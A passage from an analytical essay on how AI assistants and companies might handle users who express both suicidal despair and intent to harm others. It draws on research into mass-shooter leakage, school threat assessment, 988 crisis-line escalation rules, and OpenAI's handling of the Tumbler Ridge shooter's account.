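*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) used a larger sample and a narrower definition. It studied 170 people who carried out American shootings between 1966 and 2019 that killed at least four victims in a public place. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had leaked their intent. Fifty-three had been suicidal beforehand and another 68 meant to die in the attack, about seven in ten altogether. The paper also cites the earlier Secret Service finding that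 in 81% of the school attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand.

| Study | Attackers | Suicidal | Shared their intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe School Initiative (2002) | 41 school attackers, 1974–2000 | 78%, including gestures | Someone else knew before 81% of attacks |
| U.S. Secret Service (2019) | 35 school attackers, 2008–2017 | 60% | 77%, including threats to the target |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters, 2000–2013 | 48%, with 44% unknown | 56% |
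| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass shooters, 1966–2019 | 31% beforehand; another 40% meant to die | 46.5% |

Peterson and colleagues compared two explanations for why people planning a shooting tell others beforehand, a wish for fame and a cry for help. Of the 53 attackers who had been suicidal before the attack, 35 leaked their intent, compared with 15 of the 47 who showed no suicidality. After adjusting for age, location and several other factors, the odds of leaking were 3.7 times as high for attackers with earlier suicidality and 7 times as high for those with earlier counselling. The estimate for suicidality is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 (no effect) to 13.6.

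No measure of fame-seeking was clearly associated with leakage. *Errors in Table* (2022), a correction to the paper, gives an odds ratio of 0.3 for a fame-seeking motive, with an interval from 0.0 to 2.4. Only 12 attackers had that motive, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage may be best understood as a cry for help, and that criminal charges could make the crisis worse. But the link between leakage and counselling may partly come from record-keeping. People who have had counselling leave more records, so researchers are more likely to learn that they were suicidal and that they talked about their plans. The study also treated missing information as a "no", which would strengthen this bias. The link is still a good reason to respond to leakage with an offer of help as well as caution, since a suicidal person needs help whether or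 not they would have attacked anyone.

### Why the figures cannot be reversed

It is tempting to go from "about half of these attackers were suicidal" to "suicidal people are dangerous to others". Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(attack | suicidal) = P(suicidal | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(suicidal)

The left side is the probability that a suicidal person carries out an attack. The studies of attackers estimate only the first term on the right, the probability that an attacker was suicidal. The other two terms are base rates.

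Silver and colleagues cite a national survey in which 4% of American adults, about 10 million people, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. The FBI counted 160 active shootings in the 14 years to 2013, or about 11 a year. Even if every shooter had been suicidal, only about one suicidal adult in 900,000 would have carried out such an attack in a given year. The FBI counted 30 attacks in 2017, a record at the time, which would make the figure one in 330,000.

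Suicidal thoughts are some evidence of a higher risk of attack. At least 21 of the 63 shooters (33%) had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the year before the attack, roughly eight times the 4% in the survey, although police files and surveys don't measure the same thing. But even if suicidal thoughts made an attack eight times as likely, the risk would still be tiny, so a user who voices only despair has given an assistant almost no reason to suspect an attack.

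These calculations cover only active shootings. Killings of partners and relatives are much more common, and Jan DeMeerleer, the patient in *Volk*, killed his former fiancée and her son. People who kill a partner often announce their intention first, but estimates of how often range from 16% to 97% in the 39 publications listed by the review *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*. The killers did so in words or by threatening someone with a weapon, from a day to two years beforehand. An assistant should consider that "them" in the sample message may mean people at home.

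The studies of attackers also lack a comparison group of similar people who never attacked. Silver and colleagues call their work "purely descriptive" and warn against using it as a checklist or treating the behaviours as predictive. If 56% of equally angry people who never hurt anyone also say that they want to, leakage wouldn't help an assessor predict who will attack, even though most shooters leaked. If only 1% of them say it, leakage would be a strong sign. A study of shooters alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

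Such studies can still show what happened before attacks, who noticed and what they did about it. They can also disprove reassuring beliefs. In the FBI study, 40 shooters had a particular target, and only 22 of them had threatened or confronted that target beforehand, so the lack of a direct threat is weak evidence of safety. Each shooter had shown, on average, four or five behaviours that worried somebody, which counts against the idea that attackers give no warning signs.

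### Transient and substantive threats

Since no single sign can identify an attacker, assessors have to work out what a particular threat means. The best-known procedure for schools is the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, which Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia first developed as the Virginia guidelines. The procedure has up to five steps. A team that usually includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer carries them out:

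1. The team evaluates the threat. It interviews the student, the target and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words and what each person thought they meant.
2. It tries to resolve the threat as transient. If the student was joking or briefly angry and can explain, apologise and make amends, the case can end here, with counselling or discipline if needed.
3. If the threat is substantive, the team takes steps to protect and warn the target. It treats a threat to hit or fight someone as serious, and a threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone as very serious.
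4. For a very serious threat, the team carries out a safety evaluation. A mental health professional assesses the student, and the police look for evidence of planning.
5. The team puts a safety plan into effect and keeps checking whether it works.

An assistant that receives the sample message can do part of the first step by asking who "them" refers to and what has happened, but it can't ask the writer's colleagues. The second step is harder, because a user can type "only joking" and the assistant has little to check it against except the rest of the conversation. A school team, by contrast, can see whether the student makes amends over the following week.

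In a randomised trial in 2012, Cornell, Allen and Fan assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to keep their usual approach to discipline, and compared what happened to 201 students who had made threats. In schools that used the guidelines, a student's odds of getting counselling were about four times as high, the odds of a meeting with the parents were about two and a half times as high, and the odds of a long suspension were about two thirds lower. The trial couldn't show whether the guidelines prevent attacks, because attacks are so rare that 40 schools would probably have had none either way.

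The lighter discipline may itself make schools safer. The U.S. Secret Service warns that punishment does not prevent attacks, and that removing a student from school may not always be the safest option. Seventeen of the 41 attacks in its 2019 study came within a week of the attacker's return from an absence, such as a holiday, an illness or a suspension, and two attackers were suspended at the time. Banning a user from an AI assistant carries a similar risk, and unlike a school, the company usually has no parents to call and no date for the user's return.

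Even a careful assessment can fail. Before one of the attacks in the 2019 study, 15 students reported threats that a boy had made on the school bus. The school suspended him, interviewed him and his family, teachers and classmates, and had an officer check his home for weapons. The team learned that he had spoken of a "dream of killing students". It rated him 4 on a scale from 1 (highest risk) to 5, and he later attacked the school. A company's reviewers, who have far less information, will make similar mistakes.

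Asking the right question isn't always enough, even when the person answers honestly. Another attacker, a 15-year-old girl, entered an outpatient mental health programme six months before she stabbed two classmates. A counsellor asked her about suicidal or homicidal thoughts, which is the question James Knoll thought DeMeerleer's psychiatrist should have asked, and she described imagining stabbing people at school. After an answer like that, someone needs to check for a plan and stay in touch.

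Peterson and colleagues doubt that threats should be sorted into transient and substantive. Of the 79 attackers who leaked their intent, 44 spoke only of violence in general, not of a shooting, and an assessor might dismiss such a remark. This is a problem if "transient" means that nobody does anything more. The guidelines avoid it by allowing counselling for a student whose threat is transient. An assistant can likewise offer crisis support before it knows whether the threat to other people is real, and ask about that threat in the same reply.

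### Warning behaviours and last resort

In 2011, the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed another way to organise the signs. They described eight warning behaviours, patterns that may indicate a growing risk of an attack. The middle column below gives examples of what an AI company could find in a user's conversations, and the last column shows what it would have to learn elsewhere.

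| Warning behaviour | In a chat log | From interviews or records |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions about a target, weapons or security | Purchases, visits to the site |
| Fixation: growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work or social life suffers | The same person coming up in chat after chat | Trouble at work, lost friendships |
| Identification: seeing oneself as a warrior or as a successor to earlier attackers | Praise for past attackers | Photos, clothing, posts elsewhere |
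| Novel aggression: a first act of violence, to test one's ability | Only what the user admits | Police, school or family accounts |
| Energy burst: more frequent or varied activity related to the target | A sudden rise in messages about the target | Travel, purchases, contact with the target |
| Leakage: telling a third party of an intent to do harm | A statement of intent | What friends or colleagues have heard |
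| Last resort: believing that violence is the only option left | Statements that time or choices have run out | Recent losses, deadlines, sources of help |
| Directly communicated threat: a threat made to the target or the police | A draft of the threat | Whether anyone received it |

Last resort is the most important of these for the combined case because it involves both despair and violence. In Aaron Beck's theory, hopelessness can make suicide look like a workable answer. In last resort, the person sees violence against others as the only answer, thinks it is justified, and feels it must happen soon. Someone who has given up on their own future also has less to lose, so prison or death may no longer deter them.

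The sample message fits this description only in part. "I'm done" suggests the writer has run out of options, but the rest is only a wish, with no deadline. "They've left me no choice, and it has to be before the hearing on Friday" would be much closer to last resort. An assistant can find out more by asking what the writer thinks will happen if things stay as they are, whether they dread anything coming up, and whether anyone could still help. If the writer mentions a sister they could ring tonight, they still see another option, and the assistant can encourage them to call her.

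There is a little evidence that last resort distinguishes attackers from other worrying people. In a 2014 study, Meloy and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with 17 students who had caused concern but turned out to have no intent to attack. Last resort was more common among the shooters, as were pathway, fixation, identification and novel aggression. The study has a comparison group, which the larger American studies lack, but it is tiny, and the researchers knew much more about the students than an AI company knows about its users.

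Whether a message to an AI assistant counts as leakage may depend on the definition. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, defines leakage as a communication to a third party, which may be an internet audience. Someone typing to an assistant may think of the chat as a private diary, but Silver and colleagues count journals and poems as possible leakage, so a chat would probably qualify under their definition. Whether the user expects anyone to read the message affects how to interpret it. Telling a friend may be a way of asking to be stopped, as the cry-for-help explanation suggests, while a user who expects nobody to read the chat has less reason to exaggerate for effect and may also be less guarded.

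The Pittsburgh case also shows that an attacker may write little beforehand. The killer posted less in the week before the attack and nothing the day before, and he leaked his intent only a minute before going in. If he had been talking to an assistant instead, its operator might have noticed only that he had stopped. Most users who stop writing have lost interest or feel better, so silence is a poor reason to escalate a case.

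Most of the signs in these studies were spoken or physical rather than written. In the FBI study, somebody noticed something worrying in the shooter's speech in 95% of cases, physical actions in 86%, writing in 27% and online behaviour in 16%. Written signs were more common in the later Secret Service study of students, where about half posted something worrying online and 57% sent a worrying electronic message to a particular person. All these attacks happened before AI assistants were in common use, so the studies can't show how often attackers now confide in one.

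Access to weapons is the most serious gap. Of the 25 school attackers who used guns, 19 got them from the home of a parent or close relative, and several knew the code to the safe or where the keys were. An assistant can ask whether there is a gun in the house, and suicide prevention is a good reason to ask, but it can't check a "no". Therapists have a similar problem. The U.S. Secret Service points out that standard mental health evaluations don't include criminal records, interviews with people who know the student, or a search of the home, so it wants mental health professionals to work in a team with teachers and the police. An AI company could fill some of these gaps only by going to the police.

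### Nihilistic violent extremism

American investigators now use the category "nihilistic violent extremism", which sounds as though it would fit a user who writes that nothing matters. In a Lawfare podcast, the extremism researcher Jacob Ware says the term first appeared in March 2025, in court documents about a young man who, according to Ware, had murdered his parents and ultimately wanted to kill President Trump. The FBI uses it for people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse. The podcast also links the term to 764, an online network that coerces children into harming themselves and making sexual images.

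Nihilistic extremism has little to do with nihilism as a philosophical view. Zacharias Pieri of the University of South Florida, quoted by PolitiFact, says nihilistic extremists often have no clear objective, unlike extremists who want to change a particular policy. He describes them as "gamifying violence in real life." The FBI's definition also doesn't mention hopelessness or a wish to die.

Supporters of the category think it describes something that older labels miss. In *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, Ware (2025) argues that it fits many recent attacks, including school shootings, that officials wouldn't usually count as terrorism. An article in Just Security reports that a review of earlier federal cases found more than two dozen arrests that would fit. According to the article, some of the criticism is overstated, and the FBI had probably been working towards the term for years.

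Critics mostly object that the category is too broad. According to another Just Security article, most extremists hate society, since white supremacists hate it for being multicultural and jihadists for its religious pluralism. Members of both movements have also tried to make society collapse as a way to achieve political change. Clifford, a threat intelligence analyst, calls the definition faulty and wants to retire the term. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, sees the category as a way to draw attention away from right-wing violence and says it could apply to almost anyone. Even Ware, who defends the category, warns in Al Jazeera's *What is nihilistic violent extremism, blamed for most mass shootings in US?* (2025) that prosecutors or a politicised FBI could use it to obscure other ideologies, especially white supremacy.

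The critics have the better case if the aim is to decide which users are dangerous. In the FBI's own study of 63 active shooters, ideology or hatred of a group was the main grievance for only four. Six more fell into a miscellaneous category that included "general hatred of others." Most resented something that had happened to them personally, such as a rejection or the loss of a job. An assistant would learn more by asking what happened to the user than by looking for nihilistic language.

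"Nothing matters any more" expresses no hatred of society or wish for its collapse, and "some of them" suggests particular people. A system that treated such language as a sign of extremism would mostly flag people in despair. Before the new category existed, the FBI stated that strong rhetoric or a "generalized philosophic embrace of violent tactics" may not amount to violent extremism. Praise for past attackers is different, because it may be a sign of identification with them. Any mention of a group like 764 is also different. A young user who describes pressure from such a group may be one of its victims, and the assistant should ask whether someone is telling them to hurt themselves or other people.

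## How the 988 crisis line decides when to send emergency services

A crisis line counsellor has about as little information as an AI assistant. The person is usually a stranger, and in a text chat the counsellor sees only what the person types. In the United States, people in crisis can call, text or chat online with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which replaced an older national hotline number in July 2022. KFF, a health policy organisation, has counted 23.3 million contacts since then (*988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, 2026). More than 200 independent local centres answer them under common rules from the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health.

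### Asking about suicide

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat. The question about thoughts covers several days because some people find it easier to start with how they felt earlier in the week. Counsellors also ask about actions because someone who has already swallowed pills may need an ambulance before a conversation.

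988 counselors ask everyone about suicide because contacting a suicide prevention line is itself a reason to ask. An AI assistant has no such reason when a user wants help with a spreadsheet, but the sample message, "I'm done, and I'd like some of them to go with me," is reason enough to ask in the first reply.

Asking people about suicide doesn't appear to plant the idea, although many worry that it could. Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested this in a 2005 trial with 2,342 high school students in New York State. Half of them, chosen at random, answered a survey with questions about suicide, and the rest answered one without them. Two days later, the students who had answered the suicide questions were no more distressed than the others and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. A 2014 review of 13 studies also found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked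 about them. This is good evidence that an assistant can ask about suicide directly, although it doesn't cover questions about violence.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor has to assess four things: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, the rules of a centre that answers texts and chats, lists what belongs under each. Desire includes hopelessness, psychological pain and feeling trapped. Intent covers plans, preparations and saying they mean to die. Capability includes having the means, earlier attempts and being drunk or high. Buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as friends, reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, or the conversation itself. Counsellors should learn most of this by listening rather than reading out a list.

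988 considers risk imminent if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. A counsellor may conclude this when a caller wants to die, intends to act on that desire, and has the capability to do so. Someone who wishes they were dead but has no plan and has a sister in the next room is in much less immediate danger than someone alone with a loaded gun.

### The Columbia scale

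The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a widely used way to sort suicidal thoughts by severity. Its short screening version has five levels:

1. The person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. They think about killing themselves, but not about how.
3. They have thought about a method but don't intend to act.
4. They have some intention of acting but no detailed plan.
5. They have worked out at least part of a plan and intend to carry it out.

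Level 1 on the scale is passive suicidal ideation, and the higher levels are active ideation. Levels 4 and 5 involve intent, so researchers sometimes use them to select people at high risk. A separate question covers behaviour, such as collecting pills or making an attempt. 988 centres don't have to use this scale, as long as their own assessment covers the four areas.

A user who says "I'm done" could be at any of the five levels. An assistant can narrow it down by asking whether they wish they were dead or are thinking of killing themselves, and then whether they have a method in mind and intend to use it.

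### Safety plans

The counsellor then tries to agree on a safety plan with the person. The plan is a short written list, ideally in the person's own words. It covers the signs that a crisis is starting, ways to cope or find distraction, people and professionals to contact, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Mental Health Minnesota suggests leaving a gun with a friend or locking pills in a box, and asks counsellors to have the person repeat the plan back. When despair and violent thoughts appear together, getting the gun out of the house reduces the danger to everyone.

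The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed this kind of plan. In 2018, they and their colleagues reported a study of suicidal patients, mostly men, at emergency departments for American veterans. Staff at some hospitals made a safety plan with 1,186 patients and phoned them at least twice afterwards, while 454 patients at other hospitals received usual care. Over six months, medical records showed suicidal behaviour in 3.03% of the patients with plans and 5.29% of the others. That is 43% lower, or about one fewer patient with suicidal behaviour for every 44 who had a plan. Patients got whichever care their hospital provided, so other differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. Later papers sometimes mistakenly call the study a randomised trial.

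A recent randomised trial reached a similar figure. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, recruited 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent in the past month. They followed the 655 who were released. All had extra monitoring and emergency referrals, and about half also made a safety plan and received phone calls from the same clinician. Over the next year, those with plans averaged 1.82 suicide events (attempts, preparations or hospital stays), compared with 3.11 for the others.

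The plans seem to have worked mainly by preventing repeated crises. About 45% of people with plans and 47% of those without had no suicide event, and the time to the first event was also similar. But only 3.5% of people with plans had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of those without.

The evidence for safety planning is weaker in young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found five studies of safety planning on its own, which together showed no reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts. This suggests that the follow-up calls in the two adult studies may have mattered, but all five studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, so the result doesn't show that the plans fail. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) pooled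 23 trials in adults and found that brief help, such as a few therapy sessions, phone calls or postcards, reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%. An assistant can help a user write a plan, but in an ordinary chat it can't phone two days later to check on them.

An assistant also shouldn't ask the user to promise to stay alive. Doctors once used such promises, called "no-suicide contracts", but *Safety Planning*, a paper on patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, reports no evidence that they reduce suicidal behaviour. They may also lead patients to hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician, and an assistant shouldn't encourage users to do the same.

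### Sending emergency services without consent

If the risk is imminent, counsellors have to take the least invasive step that keeps the caller safe. A friend might stay with the caller or drive them to hospital, or a mobile crisis team of mental health workers might visit. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to alert, is similar.

Counsellors must ask for police, firefighters or an ambulance, even without the person's consent, if the person can't or won't do anything to make themselves safer and either an attempt is in progress or the risk is imminent. This is a last resort, which crisis lines used to call "active rescue". A supervisor must be available at all hours and must review every request, ideally within 72 hours. The centre must also find out whether the responders reached the person.

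The network adopted national guidelines because counsellors had been doing too little. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a study in which researchers listened in on calls to an earlier hotline network in 2003 and 2004. On 33 of the calls, the caller was in the middle of a suicide attempt, and counsellors sent emergency services on only six of these. Eight callers changed their minds, but on ten calls the counsellor did not attempt a rescue.

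Counsellors now send emergency services on a small share of calls. Drapeau's largest set of figures covers almost two million calls between 2019 and 2023, at centres that reported their data. Counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of these calls, and on 0.8% of all calls they did so and recorded that the person had not agreed. When the risk was imminent, they sent help with consent about 25% of the time and without consent another 25%. Responders couldn't find the person in a further 8% of these imminent-risk calls. The centres may have defined the categories differently.

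Practice also seems to depend on which centre answers. In 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between their callers probably don't explain the whole gap. A later study of 491 imminent-risk calls to eight centres found that on about 39%, counsellors had reduced the danger enough to make a rescue unnecessary. This supports talking to people before sending anyone, although the counsellors were judging their own calls.

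Consent is harder to get when the counsellor can't speak to the person at risk. When people called about their own imminent risk in mid-2021, counsellors sent help with and without consent about equally often. When a friend or relative called, counsellors sent help without consent on 28% of imminent-risk calls and with it on 16%. Another study of such calls found that counsellors were more likely to contact emergency services when they weren't sure whether an attempt was under way. A company reviewer who reads a chat but can't question the user has the same problem. 988 requires its centres to try to reach the person directly. Similarly, an AI company could have a trained person contact the user before it decides whether to call the police.

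Nobody knows how many lives these visits save. Centres count how often they send help, but these counts don't show what would have happened otherwise. The evidence for crisis lines in general is better but still limited. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of phone lines, all of which reported that callers were less distressed afterwards. Some of these callers would have felt better without the call, and feeling better after a conversation is little evidence of how a police visit affects people.

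### How poorly anyone predicts suicide

The rule on sending help requires counsellors to predict what a person will soon do, and nobody does this well. A 2017 meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Predictions had not improved over that period. Franklin and colleagues hoped that machine learning would do better by combining many factors at once. But a 2019 review of such models found that in most of them, no more than 1% of the people classed as high risk went on to die by suicide. Because suicide is rare, even these models produce more false alarms than correct predictions.

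Hotline ratings do carry some information. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed young people whom a Chinese hotline had rated as high risk. Of the 1,656 who could be reached again, 278 (17%) harmed themselves with suicidal intent or attempted suicide within a year. The true share may be higher, because the callers who could not be reached had more often reported strong intent. Even 17% is a very high rate, but most of the callers reached did not act within a year, and 988 counsellors have to judge what will happen within hours.

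The psychiatrist Robert Simon, whom Drapeau quotes, wrote in 2006 that the word "imminence" casts "a spell of certitude where none exists." Suicide risk can change from one minute to the next, so a person can be safe at the end of a call and in danger that night. Drapeau wants 988 to define "imminence" more precisely, including how short a "very short time frame" is. AI companies that report only "imminent" threats should define the term more precisely too.

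Good practice uses the assessment to decide what help to offer, rather than to predict who will die. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People*, the plan for an Irish trial, notes that recent guidelines advise against using risk scales to predict suicide in young people and recommend a full assessment of the person's situation and a safety plan instead. This approach suits an AI assistant, because asking about a gun and helping the user contact a friend are worthwhile even if the user was never going to act. Only the decision to send emergency services without the user's consent depends heavily on prediction.

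### The dispute over consent

Some crisis lines, including Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by trans people, refuse to send emergency services without consent. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent and for more money for voluntary care. The report draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews about people's experiences with hotlines. It describes how contacting a hotline can lead to a police visit or a psychiatric hospital, which callers often don't know. People who had a bad experience may have been more likely to take part, so the report shows what can go wrong but can't show how common such experiences are.

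In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that 988 would send law enforcement if they used it, and 40% worried about being forced to go to hospital. If even a small share of these people avoid calling, they may outnumber the callers who are sent police, and some of them will be suicidal. Justice Clark made the same objection to the duty to warn, that it would deter people from seeking help.

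In a 2024 statement on why it sometimes involves the police, 988 acknowledges that police visits can injure or kill people, cause trauma and shame, leave them with large bills, and deter them from seeking help again. It also accepts that the value of a police response for preventing suicide is questionable. But it argues that suicidal people usually have mixed feelings about dying, and that someone who calls a suicide prevention line probably wants to live at least in part. Distress, psychosis or drugs can also stop people from seeing any other way out, so they may refuse help they would otherwise want.

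988's argument for intervening without consent is convincing when someone has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness. It is much less convincing when a caller sounds desperate but hasn't acted, because the danger is uncertain and a visit from emergency services may increase it. Even when the argument justifies intervening, it doesn't justify sending police if a mobile crisis team is available. It is also weaker for AI assistants, since a user who opened a chatbot to vent did not choose a service whose stated purpose is to prevent suicide.

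A middle position is to be open about sending help without a caller's consent. In CrisisCrowd's 2023 survey of about 50 crisis counsellors, some had learned how to tell callers that this was happening. Others had instructions never to mention it, even when they wanted to. Telling callers removes the shock of police at the door, but they may leave before anyone arrives. An AI company can at least explain its rules before a user confides anything, which would mean fewer disclosures but wouldn't betray anyone's trust.

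### When the caller threatens someone else

The national rules barely cover violence. John Draper, a former director of the Lifeline, writes in *Developing Crisis Service Tools For Preventing Harm to Others* that the Lifeline has national standards for assessing suicide risk but none for violence, and that it only gave centres a tip sheet on violence in 2022. The 2024 policy still defines imminent risk only in terms of suicide, but 988's explanation of when it involves the police covers imminent harm "to self or others".

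Local centres have had to work out the rest themselves. Mental Health Minnesota tells counsellors to treat violent or homicidal thoughts much as they treat suicidal ones. Counsellors connect with the person, check whether anyone is in danger now, assess desire, intent, capability and buffers, and agree on a safety plan. They also offer a follow-up call to anyone with current homicidal thoughts. The centre warns that someone who is both suicidal and homicidal may describe killing another person as an act of mercy. The "them" in the sample message could be people the writer loves and doesn't want to leave behind, so an assistant shouldn't ask only about people who have hurt the writer.

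Draper helped the company Behavioral Health Link adapt the same four areas for its crisis-care software. The questions change a little when the danger is to others. A wish to hurt people may be aimed at one neighbour or at a whole group. Capability depends on weapons and on whether the person can reach the target, so a threat against someone in the same office is more worrying than one against someone across the country. Buffers include fear of prison or of losing a career. A counsellor can draw on these fears, but they may mean little to someone who expects to die in the attack.

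Draper also describes a combined case from 2006. A young man in Colorado called the Lifeline after a television drama about a school shooting showed its number. He said he planned to shoot people at his school and kill himself. The counsellor listened, helped him feel less alone, and persuaded him to agree to a police visit. Officers found guns and ammunition and took him into custody. The counsellor later testified at his hearing, and the court sent him for treatment. One case can't show how often this works, but in this one the counsellor was able to both support the caller and protect the school.

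When a caller threatens someone else, the support stays largely the same, but the centre may have to warn the intended victim as well as contact people who can help the caller, as it does for suicide. The Washington State Department of Health's *Washington 988 Lifeline Crisis Center Best Practice Guidelines* (2024) tell mental health professionals to warn both the victim and the police if someone makes an actual threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable person. Unlike 988's own rule, this duty doesn't depend on the attack being imminent.

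The Washington guidelines have two gaps that would also be a problem for an AI company. They quote the "reasonably identifiable" test from a state statute, then say that *Volk* sets the current scope of the duty, although the court in *Volk* extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named. They also place the duty on professionals, but allow 988 centres to employ counsellors with no formal qualifications. A counsellor who hears a vague threat may not know whether the threat triggers the duty or whether the duty applies to them at all.

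The *Threat Assessment Job Aid* (2023) from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which runs an information and support line, is narrower. It defines a "serious incident" as an explicit threat of imminent serious harm or death to a clearly identified victim, which can be a business or other organisation. The sample message wouldn't meet that definition or trigger the Washington statute. Under Mental Health Minnesota's procedure, though, an indirect threat from someone who may be suicidal is reason to ask who "them" refers to and whether the writer has a plan or a weapon.

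## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been writing about gun violence, but it didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself. Her case now dominates the argument over when AI companies should report users, although most of what the public knows about the chats comes from unnamed insiders and lawsuits.

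### From the flag to the attack

An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter, the attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

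The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the attacker. The company says it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

On 10 February the 18-year-old attacker shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13, and wounded about 25 other people. The Northern Light's *Belligham resident arrested in connection to February B.C. school shooting* recounts that she exchanged fire with the police when they arrived and then killed herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, or RCMP (2026), which polices the town, says its first officers responded within minutes. Six people still died at the school, so the better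 chances to prevent the killings came in the months before.

### What is known about the attacker's despair

The attacker died by suicide. The Journal reports that before the attack, local police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Afterward, investigators began reviewing her past contact with mental health professionals.

*‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) describes the attacker's private messages, which the FBI included in a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice. In August 2025 she compared possible places for a mass shooting, partly by where she would rather die. In December she asked whether she would have fans afterwards. She apparently expected to die and hoped for notoriety, so neither a cry for help nor a wish for fame explains her messages on its own.

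None of this shows that she told ChatGPT she was suicidal, and the public accounts of the June 2025 chats mention only violence. If she also expressed despair, the reviewers saw both together and had good reason to consider crisis support. If she didn't, they saw only the violent ideation, and the assistant might have uncovered any despair by asking about her own life.

The accounts also disagree about how serious the violent part of the chats was. The Journal's sources spoke of "scenarios", which could include fiction. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a lawsuit on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old, according to which the automated flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may just be the name of a category in OpenAI's detection system. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the chats "posed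 a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning.

These accounts also don't describe how ChatGPT answered. The first lawsuits allege that the model GPT-4o played a crucial role in the events, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI says it trains its models to discourage real-world harm. Without the full conversation, we can't judge whether ChatGPT calmed the attacker, encouraged her, or simply wrote what she asked for.

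### What "imminent and credible" required

OpenAI told the Journal that it would have reported the account only if it had found a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A risk is credible if there is good reason to think the person might act, and imminent if they might act soon. The company said it weighs the danger of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause, especially to young people if officers arrive unannounced.

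Reviewers need more concrete criteria than those two adjectives. OpenAI's later account of its changes implies that its reviewers had looked for a target, a means and a time. A user who named a school, had a gun and gave a date would have supplied all three. The sample message includes none of them, and neither would several days of violent scenarios without real people or places.

Reviewers can look for these details in the text, as with the factors in *Smith v. Jones*. But OpenAI's reviewers apparently had only what the user volunteered, and people planning an attack have no reason to tell a chatbot the date unless they want help with something that depends on it.

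The requirement that a threat be "imminent" causes a separate problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew in June 2025 when it would happen could truthfully have said it wasn't imminent. The requirement makes sense for deciding whether to send officers right away, but it's a poor way to decide whether anyone should look into the case. *Smith v. Jones* partly avoids this problem by using a looser sense of "imminent" that requires urgency but not a near date.

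The exact rule is also unclear. The Standard quotes OpenAI's statement as referring to a "credible or imminent plan", while the Journal's version requires a risk that is both credible and imminent. Under the Standard's wording, reviewers could report a credible plan that had no date. But a plan is harder to establish than a risk, since someone can be dangerous before they have worked out what to do. The differences may just be loose drafting, but nobody outside the company could check them against a published rule.

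### The revised criteria

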